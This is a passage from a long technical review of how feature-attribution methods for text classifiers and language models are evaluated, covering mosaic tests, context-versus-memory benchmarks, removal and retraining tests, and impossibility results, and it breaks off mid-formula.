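Planting a token changes the training data, so this method can't test attributions for a classifier that is already in use. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart et al., 2024) avoids retraining by combining ordinary sentences into "mosaics". Each mosaic contains sentences that the classifier labels correctly, half from a target class and half from other classes, joined in random order with separator tokens. Attribution scores in favour of the target class should appear in that class's sentences, and scores against it should appear in the others.

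To calculate the TextFocus score, one first divides each word's score by the length of its sentence, so that long sentences don't dominate. Let P be the sum of the positive scores and N the sum of the negative scores without their minus signs. Then:

TextFocus = (P in target + N in others) / (all P + all N)

Suppose the target class is "negative review" and the mosaic consists of "The plot lacks cohesion" and "A warm and funny film". In the first sentence, the positive scores add up to 0.80 and the negative ones to −0.08. Dividing their absolute values by the sentence's four words gives 0.20 and 0.02. In the second, the sums are 0.20 and −0.60, and dividing by five gives 0.04 and 0.12. TextFocus is therefore (0.20 + 0.12) / 0.38 = 0.84. Random scores would give an average TextFocus of 0.5.

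Mariotti and colleagues compared six methods on three versions of DistilBERT, which classify short film reviews, long film reviews and the emotions in tweets. Mosaics of long reviews had two parts and the others had four.

| Method | Short reviews | Long reviews | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
| The other four | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

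The other four were averaged gradients, gradient times input, a gradient-based version of Shapley values, and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a baseline back through the network. To check the test itself, Mariotti and colleagues gave a classifier random parameters. The average score for integrated gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, so the test responds to what a classifier has learned.

### Did the answer come from the context or from memory?

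When a language model answers questions about a document, the answer may come from the document or from what the model learned in training. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) builds cases where the answer shows which one the model used. The model is first asked a question without any context, such as where the football club Newport County has its headquarters, and it answers "Newport". It is then given a passage stating that the headquarters are in Ankara. If it now answers "Ankara", it used the passage, and if it still answers "Newport", it relied on memory.

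In a second scenario, the passage is off topic but contains a tempting wrong answer. A third has two passages that contradict both the model's memory and each other, and a fourth combines a contradictory passage with an irrelevant one. Sun and colleagues used four datasets and five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They compared attention weights, integrated gradients, and ablation, which involves replacing one token at a time and recording the effect on the answer.

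They also introduced a method called MechLight. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own attention weights. MechLight finds the head that most favours the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights as the attribution.

One test measured how much the five highest scores in the passage reduced uncertainty about the source of the answer. With one contradictory passage, ablation typically removed 19.8 percent of the uncertainty, MechLight 16.5 percent, and integrated gradients and attention only about 9 percent. With two passages, where the task was to identify which one the model had used, MechLight removed 24.9 percent and ablation 17.9 percent.

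Another test checked whether each method ranked the answer word highly when the model had copied it from the passage. The score is 1 divided by the word's rank, so third place scores 0.33. With one contradictory passage, MechLight scored 0.345, integrated gradients 0.310, ablation 0.175 and attention 0.147. Integrated gradients can therefore often locate the answer in the passage but give little indication of whether the model took it from there.

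Sun and colleagues conclude that MechLight is the best of the four methods, but it removes at most a quarter of the uncertainty in these comparisons. It also requires a rival answer, which the test supplies but a user may not have. All four methods did worse on long passages. Given two long passages, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favour the second, while attention and MechLight tended to favour the first. Removal tests would have ranked the methods differently. On Pythia-6.9B, one of the models tested, integrated gradients had higher comprehensiveness than MechLight in all four reported comparisons.

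### Different tests have different winners

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) trains BERT models to tell apart male, female and non-binary versions of 1,610 sentences. The versions differ only in their gendered words, and the test measures how much of the total attribution falls on those words. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives six language models a list of examples to learn a rule from. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa", which fits both adding two letters and doubling. Only one example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. A good attribution should give that example one of the two highest scores.

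| Test | Models | Best method | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted tokens | BERT | Gradient size | Mediocre, depends on baseline |
| Planted tokens | Recurrent network | No single winner | Among the best |
| Gendered words | BERT | Integrated gradients | Best |
| Mosaics | DistilBERT | Integrated gradients, or LIME on long reviews | Best or second |
| Context or memory | Five language models | MechLight | Weak on source, good on answer word |
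| Decisive example | Six language models | Deleting each example, then gradient size | Worst gradient method |

Some of the disagreement arises because the scores mean different things. The size of a gradient shows how sensitive the output is to a word but not whether the word counts for or against the prediction. In a mosaic, praise affects the prediction "negative review" by counting against it, so a method that ignores signs would get about 0.5 even if it were accurate. This could also explain the conflicting scores for "eastwood", since a word that counts strongly against a prediction can have the largest gradient and the lowest signed score.

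Differences in implementation could explain some of the rest. Mariotti and colleagues increased the number of steps in integrated gradients until the error was below 1 percent, while Sun and colleagues always used ten steps.

The tests agree more about which methods fail. Averaged gradients did badly on BERT with planted tokens and performed at chance on mosaics. Attention weights did badly on the beer reviews, on most of Ye and colleagues' tasks and in the context tests. Known answers are most useful for identifying such failures, because a method that can't find a token that determines the label is unlikely to find a subtler cue. Passing is weaker evidence, since such a token is easy to find.

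### Is the answer really known?

The reference answer is only as reliable as the evidence that the model uses the cue. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, the models answered correctly, which logically required the decisive example, so deleting each example in turn should have identified it every time. But in one task, this method ranked the decisive example in the top two only 58 percent of the time for Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google.

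This happened because the model had a default rule. Without the decisive example, it was right 98 percent of the time when the default rule was correct and 0.5 percent of the time when the other rule was. When the default was correct, the model didn't need the example, so a low score for the example was correct and the reference answer was wrong.

Planted tokens could have the same problem. Only 9 percent of the Wikipedia comments are toxic, so a classifier would label most comments harmless with or without a "#0". Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with tokens that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

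GECOBench has a weaker safeguard, because it defines the right answer by which words are associated with the label in the data. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that a model may use only some of these words, and their measure doesn't penalise an attribution for leaving some out. They also included a baseline that scores words by their correlation with the label, without using the model. No attribution method did better than this baseline. Since a method can get the top score without using the model, the benchmark measures how well a method finds words associated with the label more than how faithfully it explains the model.

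Mosaics rest on the assumption that the classifier finds evidence for a class only in sentences of that class. Mariotti and colleagues note that a positive review may contain criticism. An attribution that correctly marks this criticism as evidence for "negative" would get a lower score, which may be one reason integrated gradients scored lower on long reviews. The assumption suits sentiment and emotions, where each class has its own vocabulary. It suits harmless comments less well, because they may contain no particular evidence of being harmless.

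The context framework avoids these problems by using only passages that contradict the model's memory. When a passage agrees with what the model already knows, as accurate documents often do, the model gives the same answer whether it uses the passage or its memory, so we can't tell which one it used.

### From planted cues to natural ones

The biggest doubt is whether success on artificial cues predicts success on real ones. An invented token has no other meaning and predicts the label perfectly, while a word like "horror" is only loosely associated with bad reviews, and its effect depends on the words around it. In Bastings and colleagues' tests of a recurrent network on long film reviews, gradient times input found a single planted token every time, but its precision fell to 0.35 when the label depended on two tokens. A method that does much worse with two invented tokens than with one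 may also do worse with real words.

Natural shortcuts can also be structural or relational patterns. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, searches for these as well as lexical patterns. Bastings and colleagues deliberately left structural and relational patterns out of their test because a reader could hardly recognise a grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. This is reasonable for comparing highlights, but it means the test can't show how often highlights miss the real cause.

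Building the model itself from a known program, as *Tracr* (2023) does for small transformers, would give more certain answers. But it makes transfer a bigger problem. *Tracr* warns that results on such models may not generalise to trained ones, which are always more complex.

Finally, the planted tokens, gendered words and copied answers are all present in the text, so these tests can't show how a method handles a prediction that depends on something missing. In an image experiment from *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red square in the corner of the training images, then mistook sheep without the square for cows. A heat map of the test image could not reveal the cause because the square wasn't there.

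## Fifth view: no current test shows that an attribution is faithful

A method that finds planted tokens may still give wrong scores for an ordinary comment and a model that nobody has tampered with. Sceptics think no existing test can show whether it does. They argue that much of the usual evidence for and against attribution methods rests on faulty inferences, but they don't claim that attributions are wrong.

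### Three faulty inferences

Ju, Zhang and colleagues describe three of these inferences, which they call logic traps, and illustrate each with an experiment (*Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, 2021).

A faithful attribution may not highlight the words people need to reach the answer, because the model may reach it in some other way. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it reached 65.7 percent accuracy. When they then replaced every question with an empty string, the model still chose the same option for 64.0 percent of the items, and in most of these cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would mark words in the question as essential, but a faithful attribution for this model might give them scores near zero.

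The experiment isn't conclusive, because some answers would match by luck and a model may use the question when it is present but rely on other cues when it is missing. Ju and colleagues also concede that overlap with human rationales is some evidence of faithfulness. Most attribution methods don't use human annotations, so a close match probably reflects what the model does. But a mismatch is not evidence against the attribution.

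Testing a highlight by removing words and measuring the change in output is itself an attribution method. Deleting one word and recording the fall in probability gives that word's leave-one-out score, so the test measures how closely another method resembles leave-one-out. A large change after removing the highlighted words therefore doesn't show that the highlight is faithful.

Ju and colleagues compared leave-one-out with two other methods, Marg and HEDGE, on a BERT classifier of short film reviews. Marg replaces a word with alternatives to which BERT assigns high probability in that position. HEDGE scores a span of text by replacing everything else with padding. The table shows each method's scores on three versions of the test, where higher is better.

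| How the test alters the text | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the top words | 0.541 | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Replaces the top words with likely alternatives | 0.378 | 0.391 | 0.324 |
| Replaces the unimportant words with padding | 0.935 | 0.928 | 0.978 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles its own calculation. Marg's lead is small, and the padding test also differs from the others because it keeps the top words instead of removing them. Even so, a paper that reported only one row could present any of the three methods as the best.

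Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure quality, one could search directly for the ranking of words that maximises them. Their search builds a ranking word by word and keeps the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On short film reviews, it reached an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.740, against 0.682 for LIME and 0.218 for random scores, and was slightly faster than LIME. It also did well on most other removal measures, so Zhou and Shah recommend it as an explanation method.

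One of those other measures is closely related to the monotonicity measure that did well in Chan and colleagues' comparison. It ranked random attribution scores first, with 0.599 against 0.342 for LIME, and Zhou and Shah consider it fundamentally flawed. A measure that distinguishes real from random explanations in one study can evidently fail to do so in another.

The search also shows the circularity. If a removal measure defines a good explanation, there is little reason to use a method that doesn't optimise it, while anyone who rejects that definition needs other evidence. Zhou and Shah point out that tests with planted cues avoid this circularity, because the researcher has information that the attribution method can't access. Ju and colleagues don't discuss these tests, which is the largest gap in their argument. However, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) note in *Easy to Decide, Hard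 to Agree* that planted cues provide a correct answer only for the few inserted words.

Removal scores can rise while the highlights stay the same. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that leaves a model's predictions and explanations unchanged but changes its confidence on texts with words removed. If a filter is 70 percent confident on a full comment and the procedure lowers its confidence to zero whenever the highlighted words are missing, comprehensiveness is 0.70, the maximum possible for that comment. This is a good reason not to compare different models by these scores, but it matters less when comparing two highlights on the same model.

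Some researchers infer that an attribution method is unreliable if it gives different attributions for two texts that have the same meaning and get the same prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg identified this inference as one of the assumptions behind work on faithfulness. In 2021, for example, Sinha and others replaced fewer than 10 percent of the words in a text on average and found that the rank correlation between the old and new attributions dropped by over 20 percent, so they concluded that LIME and integrated gradients are fragile.

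However, the model may have processed the two texts differently. With only two classes, even two unrelated ways of processing a text would agree on the label about half the time. To show that this can happen, Ju and colleagues used a film review classifier with a built-in highlight of 20 percent of the words. They looked for synonym substitutions that kept the prediction but changed the highlight as much as possible. Replacing 10 percent of the words produced a highlight with no overlap with the original in 31.8 percent of the reviews, even when synonyms counted as the same word. Replacing 20 percent did so in 50.5 percent of the reviews.

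In those cases the classifier used different words, so a faithful attribution had to change too. The figures are enough to refute the inference, but they don't show how often this happens with ordinary paraphrases, because Ju and colleagues searched for the worst cases. They suggest testing attribution methods on models that resist such substitutions and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

### When attribution methods disagree

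Another way to validate a method is to check whether it agrees with established ones. Jain and Wallace used agreement with gradients to judge attention weights, and later papers presented higher agreement as a sign of improvement. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the established methods agree with each other.

They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.2 means the methods agree on the order of about 60 percent of the pairs, where chance is 50 percent. They compared six kinds of scores on five datasets and two models. The table shows some results for short film reviews and for MNLI, where the model decides how two sentences relate. Grad-SHAP, which builds on integrated gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, both approximate Shapley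 values.

| Pair of methods | DistilBERT: reviews / sentence pairs | Recurrent network: reviews / sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and LIME | 0.14 / 0.27 | 0.13 / 0.20 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.50 / 0.33 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 / 0.22 | 0.87 / 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 / 0.48 | 0.97 / 0.81 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.81 / 0.40 |

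On the recurrent network, most methods other than attention agree fairly well about reviews. On DistilBERT, only close relatives agree even moderately.

Neither high nor low agreement between methods can validate a method. Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP share most of their calculation, so they would share many of their errors. When attention and LIME disagree, either could be wrong. Neely and colleagues also doubt that every prediction has a single ideal ranking, since several rankings may each capture part of what a model does. They recommend checking instead whether explanations match human intuition for the task. Used as a test of faithfulness, that check would fall into the first of Ju and colleagues' traps.

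Jukić and colleagues reply that rank correlation exaggerates the disagreement. In their invented example, two methods explain the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" a score of at least 0.80 and every other word between 0.01 and 0.06, but they rank those other words in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43, although a reader would call the explanations the same. Pearson's correlation, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.99. Neely and colleagues found a similar case in real data, where nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" but the average τ was 0.01.

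The choice of measure explains only part of the disagreement between methods. For DistilBERT on short reviews, the average Pearson correlation between methods was only 0.28, compared with a τ of 0.15. Jukić and colleagues raised the Pearson correlation to 0.60 by training the model to keep its internal representation of each word close to the word's embedding. The model's F1 score fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from how a model represents text, and developers may be able to reduce it.

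The methods also agreed less on reviews that were easy to classify than on ambiguous ones (0.24 versus 0.36). Jukić and colleagues suspect that an easy text contains so much evidence that small changes barely affect the output, as in the earlier example of a comment with five insults. They acknowledge that agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if most of the methods are close to the truth, which nobody can verify.

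### The impossibility theorem

These criticisms leave open the possibility of a better test. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) proves a limit on what anyone can learn from attribution scores, even if they are calculated perfectly. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. It is linear if the attribution for a sum of functions is the sum of their attributions. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties. The theorem does not cover plain gradients, attention weights or ordinary LIME, because their scores need not add up to that difference.

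Two functions of a single number x show the problem:

f(x) = 0.5x⁴ − x

g(x) = −0.5x

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, both functions go from 0 to −0.5, so any complete method must give x a score of −0.5 in both cases. Increasing x to 1.1 lowers g to −0.55 but raises f to −0.37. A user who inferred from the score that increasing x further would lower the output would therefore be right about g and wrong about f. The score can't distinguish the two functions because it depends only on their outputs at 0 and 1. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

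The general result concerns any rule that uses the scores to decide whether a model has some behaviour, such as an output that rises when x increases slightly. Sensitivity is the probability that the rule answers yes when the model has the behaviour, and specificity is the probability that it answers no when the model doesn't. Both refer to the models on which the rule does worst. Then:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

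Someone who ignores the scores and answers yes 70 percent of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which also add up to 1. So in the worst case, using the scores is no better than guessing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. That summary is too broad, because the theorem applies only to complete and linear methods and to particular inferences from their scores.

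The theorem also assumes continuous inputs, but the same ambiguity can arise with words, which are what a user of a text classifier cares about. In the earlier filter, either "idiot" or "moron" is enough to raise the attack probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and each insult has a Shapley value of 0.4. Suppose that in a second filter each insult adds 0.4 independently. A comment with both insults gets the same probability and Shapley values from either filter, but deleting "idiot" lowers the probability to 0.5 in the second filter and has no effect in the first.

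A worst-case result doesn't show that the scores are uninformative for every model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out predictions on other inputs that would otherwise have been possible. If we know only that a model is differentiable, its gradient at one point is uninformative, because the slope can change arbitrarily fast away from that point. If we also know that the slope changes slowly, the gradient becomes informative. For instance, if the slope is 2 and changes by at most 1 per unit, a step of 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.195 and 0.205. Shapley values are likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. These results are for tabular data, and developers of language models rarely have such guarantees.

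### Which replies succeed

One reply is that faithfulness comes in degrees, so a method can be faithful enough for a stated purpose. This answers the worst-case arguments, because a method that fails for some possible models may still be reliable for the one in use. It doesn't by itself answer the objection to removal tests, because faithfulness can be measured on different scales, and the choice of scale can change which method scores best. Stating the purpose often settles that choice. If a moderator wants to know whether a filter would accept a comment without a certain word, the right test is to delete the word. Replacing it, as Marg does, tests something else.

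Sceptics may also be wrong to treat disagreement between methods as a sign of error, because the methods can measure different things. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that if a simple explanation approximates a complicated model well on one set of altered inputs, there is always another set on which it does badly. Its largest error there is at least as big as the smallest worst-case error that any explanation of that type could achieve over all inputs. LIME, which removes words, and gradients, which describe tiny changes to embeddings, can therefore both be accurate and still disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue for first checking whether two methods use the same baseline, the same changes to the input and the same definition of a missing feature.

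This reply probably explains much, but not all, of the disagreement. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are meant to approximate the same quantity, yet on DistilBERT their rankings of the words in short reviews are almost unrelated. Unless differences in settings explain the mismatch, at least one of them is a poor approximation.

The most successful reply is to test the behaviour directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Once the behaviour of interest is defined, running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs is simple and can work better than a complex attribution method. For example, deleting "idiot" and running each filter once is enough to distinguish the two filters with identical scores. The theorem does not rule out such tests, because it limits only what one can infer from the scores.

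With direct tests, attributions have a smaller role, but they are still useful for suggesting which words to delete first, since a moderator can't try every subset of words in a long comment. Deleting those words then shows whether the output changes without them. A change alone doesn't show that the model relied on them in the original comment, because the shortened comment may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

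## Does removing words reveal what the model relied on?

Most text classifiers learn from complete texts. If a removal test masks "idiot" in "You are an idiot, stop editing this page", the classifier loses the information in that word, but it also has to process a text with a missing word, which it may never have done in training. Either change could lower the attack probability, but comprehensiveness measures the whole fall as lost information. Researchers call the mismatch between altered test inputs and training inputs distribution shift. The dispute over automatic tests is largely about how much of their results this shift explains.

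In image recognition, the unfamiliarity of altered images can explain most of the accuracy lost when pixels are removed. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each test image with a constant colour. The accuracy of a network trained on intact images fell from 76.7 to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on images altered the same way reached 63.5 percent. The remaining pixels therefore held most of the necessary information, and the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such images. Text is less redundant than images, so unfamiliarity may account for less of the accuracy lost when words are removed.

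*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that a large language model may refuse to answer a prompt that reads unnaturally because words are missing. The refusal would change the output whether or not those words mattered.

### What is wrong with testing on damaged text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider the usual objection too weak. They argue that the cause of the fall is clear for a single trained model, because someone replaced the words and the output changed. Asking what the model would have done if such texts had been normal means asking about a different model with different training data.

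Their own objection is that people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike that data, the output depends heavily on the random initial weights and the developer's settings. They give the example of a BERT classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking the only word leaves just a mask token, which never appeared in the classifier's training. Suppose two such classifiers both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the bare mask 0.90 and the other 0.20. The importance of "awful" is then 0.05 in the first and 0.75 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

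Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing a word:

- deleting it, which shortens the text
- replacing it with a mask token
- setting its embedding to zeros
- blocking attention to it, so that no other word's representation can draw on it
- averaging the model's predictions over likely replacements

They trained ten BERT models and ten RoBERTa models (a variant of BERT) with different random seeds on sentence pairs and short film reviews. They then chose a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words and removed those same words in each of the five ways, so they attribute differences in accuracy to the method of removal.

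Mask tokens and blocked attention lowered performance the least, perhaps because both models saw mask tokens in pretraining. On film reviews, zeroed embeddings lowered BERT's score by up to 10.5 percentage points more than mask tokens did, and deletion lowered RoBERTa's by up to 4.7 points more than blocked attention did. Averaging over likely replacements was often more than ten points worse than the best method. A plausible replacement can suggest the wrong class, which may explain this surprising result for the only method that gives the model complete sentences. *ICE* (2026) confirms for newer language models that faithfulness results depend on how the text is altered.

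### Training the model on texts with holes

Hase and colleagues propose training the model on damaged texts so that they are no longer unusual inputs. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label but only 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. Accuracy on damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared.

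The table shows how this changed the removal scores, with sufficiency converted so that higher is better. Random search tries many random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. Local search starts from ten random highlights and changes them step by step as long as the score improves.

| Method | Sentence pairs, sufficiency: ordinary / retrained model | Yes-or-no questions, comprehensiveness: ordinary / retrained model |
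|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.52 / 0.36 |
| Anchor | 0.88 / 0.69 | 0.30 / 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.12 |
| Random search | 1.02 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.32 |
| Local search | 1.02 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.48 |

On sentence pairs, Anchor does better than LIME with an ordinary model but worse with one trained on damaged texts. The two scores of 1.02 mean that the ordinary model was more confident about a fragment than about the full text. Hase and colleagues explain that high scores are easier to find on ordinary models because unfamiliar fragments can push the model's confidence to 0 or 1.

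*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) tests a similar remedy on texts in which every word is masked. These texts contain almost no information, so the best a model can do is predict the most common class. Ordinary models did worse than that, so their outputs on masked text were not sensible guesses. Models trained on both masked and intact texts did not have this problem and lost no accuracy on intact texts, though they needed roughly twice as much training.

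This is the best answer to the objection so far, but it only works for people who train their own models. A developer who retrains an attack filter this way gets trustworthy removal scores for the new filter, but those scores may not hold for the one already in use. Hase and colleagues also concede that they can't guarantee they removed all influence of the random seed.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues used retraining differently, in a test they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets, replace the highest-scoring pixels, train a new network from scratch on the modified training images and measure its accuracy on the modified test images. They repeat this five times for each attribution method and each fraction of pixels replaced. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new network should do worse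 than one trained on images with random pixels replaced. By this test, plain gradients and integrated gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random.

The new network was trained on damaged images, so distribution shift is no longer a problem. But ROAR measures whether the removed features held information about the label that the remaining ones lack, not whether the original network used them. If accuracy falls, the original network probably did use those features. If it doesn't, either the attribution was wrong or the remaining features contain the same information.

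Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the test to text and tried to solve this problem. A classifier might rely only on "great" to classify the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is removed, a new classifier can learn the sentiment from "liked", so an attribution that correctly identified "great" would look useless. Their version masks a tenth of the words, retrains, computes new attributions for the new classifier and masks another tenth, repeating this until every word is masked. A faithful method should identify "liked" as important in the second round.

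They summarise the result as the area between two accuracy curves, relative to the largest possible area:

score = Σ (random − attribution) / Σ (random − fully masked)

Each term is a classifier's performance at one step. If performance at some step is 80 percent with random masking, 65 percent with the attribution's masking and 50 percent with everything masked, that step contributes 15 points to the numerator and 30 to the denominator.

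No attribution method was best throughout. On sentence pairs, integrated gradients had both the best score, 57 percent for RoBERTa, and the worst, −14 percent for a recurrent network. Madsen and colleagues point out that the test evaluates a type of model on a task, because every step uses a newly trained classifier. So it can't show whether a particular filter's heat maps are right.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred heat maps before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, probably because the test then removed connected patches of pixels. On bird photographs, a retrained network had 71 percent accuracy after a random half of the pixels was removed, but 28 percent after one random rectangle of the same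 area was removed. In text, highlights that cover whole phrases may have a similar advantage over scattered words, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

### The sign problem and its repair

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) give another reason why good methods do badly under ROAR. The test removes the highest-scoring features, so features that count strongly against the class stay in.

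In an invented set of 100 positive and 100 negative film reviews, "slow" occurs in 10 of the positive and 30 of the negative ones. In the negative reviews, "slow" supports the label, so it gets a high score and ROAR removes it. In the positive reviews, it counts against the label, so it gets a negative score and stays. Only a quarter of the reviews containing "slow" were positive before the removal, but all of them are afterwards. The retrained classifier learns to use "slow" as evidence of a positive review and keeps its accuracy, so the attribution does poorly on ROAR even though its scores were correct in both kinds of review.

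Madsen and colleagues had noticed this leak in text. Cai and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, such features become more informative about the label after the removal. They add that a feature can get a negative score even when it supports a class. Class probabilities sum to one, so a feature that raises one class's raw score can still lower that class's probability if it raises the other classes' scores more.

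Their solution is to keep the highest-scoring features and remove the rest, so that higher accuracy after retraining indicates a better attribution. In a second version, they briefly retrain only the final layer of the original network on a tenth of the data. This is about 100 times faster than full retraining and keeps the test closer to the model that the attribution is supposed to explain.

The repair changed the rankings. With 90 percent of the features removed, all three gradient methods tested scored worse than random under ROAR, and integrated gradients ranked first on one image dataset and last on another. Under the repaired tests, integrated gradients ranked first on all three small datasets. On a much larger dataset, it was still no better than random for a transformer.

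Cai and colleagues treat the first of these results as support for the repair because, in theory, integrated gradients should do best. This support is weak because the test is supposed to check that theory. Keeping features can also leak the label. If an attribution keeps "funny" in reviews that the classifier rated positive and "slow" in those it rated negative, the choice of words reveals the classifier's answer even when every review contains both words. All of these experiments used images, so it is unclear how well the repair works for text.

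### Soft perturbation

Another approach is to damage every word a little instead of removing some words completely. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero. If aᵢ is the attribution of word i, between 0 and 1, each number in its embedding survives with probability q:

q = aᵢ for soft sufficiency

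q = 1 − aᵢ for soft comprehensiveness

With x′ as the damaged text and m as the probability of the predicted class, the scores are:

soft sufficiency = 1 − max(0, m(x) − m(x′))

soft comprehensiveness = max(0, m(x) − m(x′))

Zhao and Aletras then rescale both test scores by the model's output for an empty input. If "idiot" has an attribution of 0.8 and "page" has 0.1, the comprehensiveness test erases about 80 percent of the numbers in the embedding of "idiot" and 10 percent of those in the embedding of "page". Two explanations that highlight the same words but give them different attributions can therefore get different results, whereas the ordinary test treats them as identical.

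The measures can be compared by their diagnosticity, the share of cases in which a measure rates a real attribution above random scores. Diagnosticity was higher for the soft versions than for the ordinary ones, rising from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. The ranking of attribution methods also changed. DeepLIFT had the second-lowest diagnosticity of five methods with ordinary comprehensiveness (0.372) and the highest with the soft version (0.561).

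Soft perturbation does better in this comparison, but its diagnosticity of 0.529 is barely above chance. Chan and colleagues had found a diagnosticity of 0.767 for ordinary comprehensiveness on BERT. Part of the gap may come from ties, which count as failures and become more common when a formula sets negative differences to zero. Whatever the cause of the gap, the advantage of soft measures is much less certain than the difference between the two studies.

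### Keeping the same amount of text

As mentioned earlier, soft measures favour methods that keep more of the text. A January 2026 paper, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, measured this for decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time. It uses a version of the test that keeps or blanks out each word as a whole, with its attribution sᵢ as the probability of keeping it. The effect on the output is the Hellinger distance H between the next-token probabilities before and after, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. With H₀ as the distance for a completely blank input:

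soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − H) / H₀, keeping words with probability sᵢ

soft comprehensiveness = H / H₀, keeping words with probability 1 − sᵢ

The table shows the uncorrected sufficiency scores for Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews. Grad-ELLM is the paper's own attribution method, and value zeroing blanks out one word at a time inside the attention layers.

| Method | Average words kept | Soft sufficiency |
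|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Random scores came second of eight methods, apparently because they kept the most words. The correction raises every score to a power α, which the software chooses separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed target π:

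(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09 average 0.42. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.60. The words' ranking by score stays the same, and all methods with the same target keep the same expected number of words. The paper repeats the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

After the correction, random scores ranked last for sufficiency on these reviews, and attention and value zeroing ranked highest. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring. Averaged over five datasets, random scores did at least as well as three of the eight real methods on both models tested. The real methods generally beat random scores only at targets above about one half, and the paper does not establish whether this is because the models need more context or because the attributions rank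 the top words badly.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the damaged texts are still just as unnatural. On yes-or-no questions, one model's comprehensiveness score for random attributions was 1.89. So blanking out some words at random typically changed the output far more than blanking out all of them, which is hard to explain by lost information alone.

### Why scores from different models are not comparable

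Even without distribution shift, a perfect attribution can score well on one model and badly on another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two simple models that add up four features, each of which is either 0 or 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

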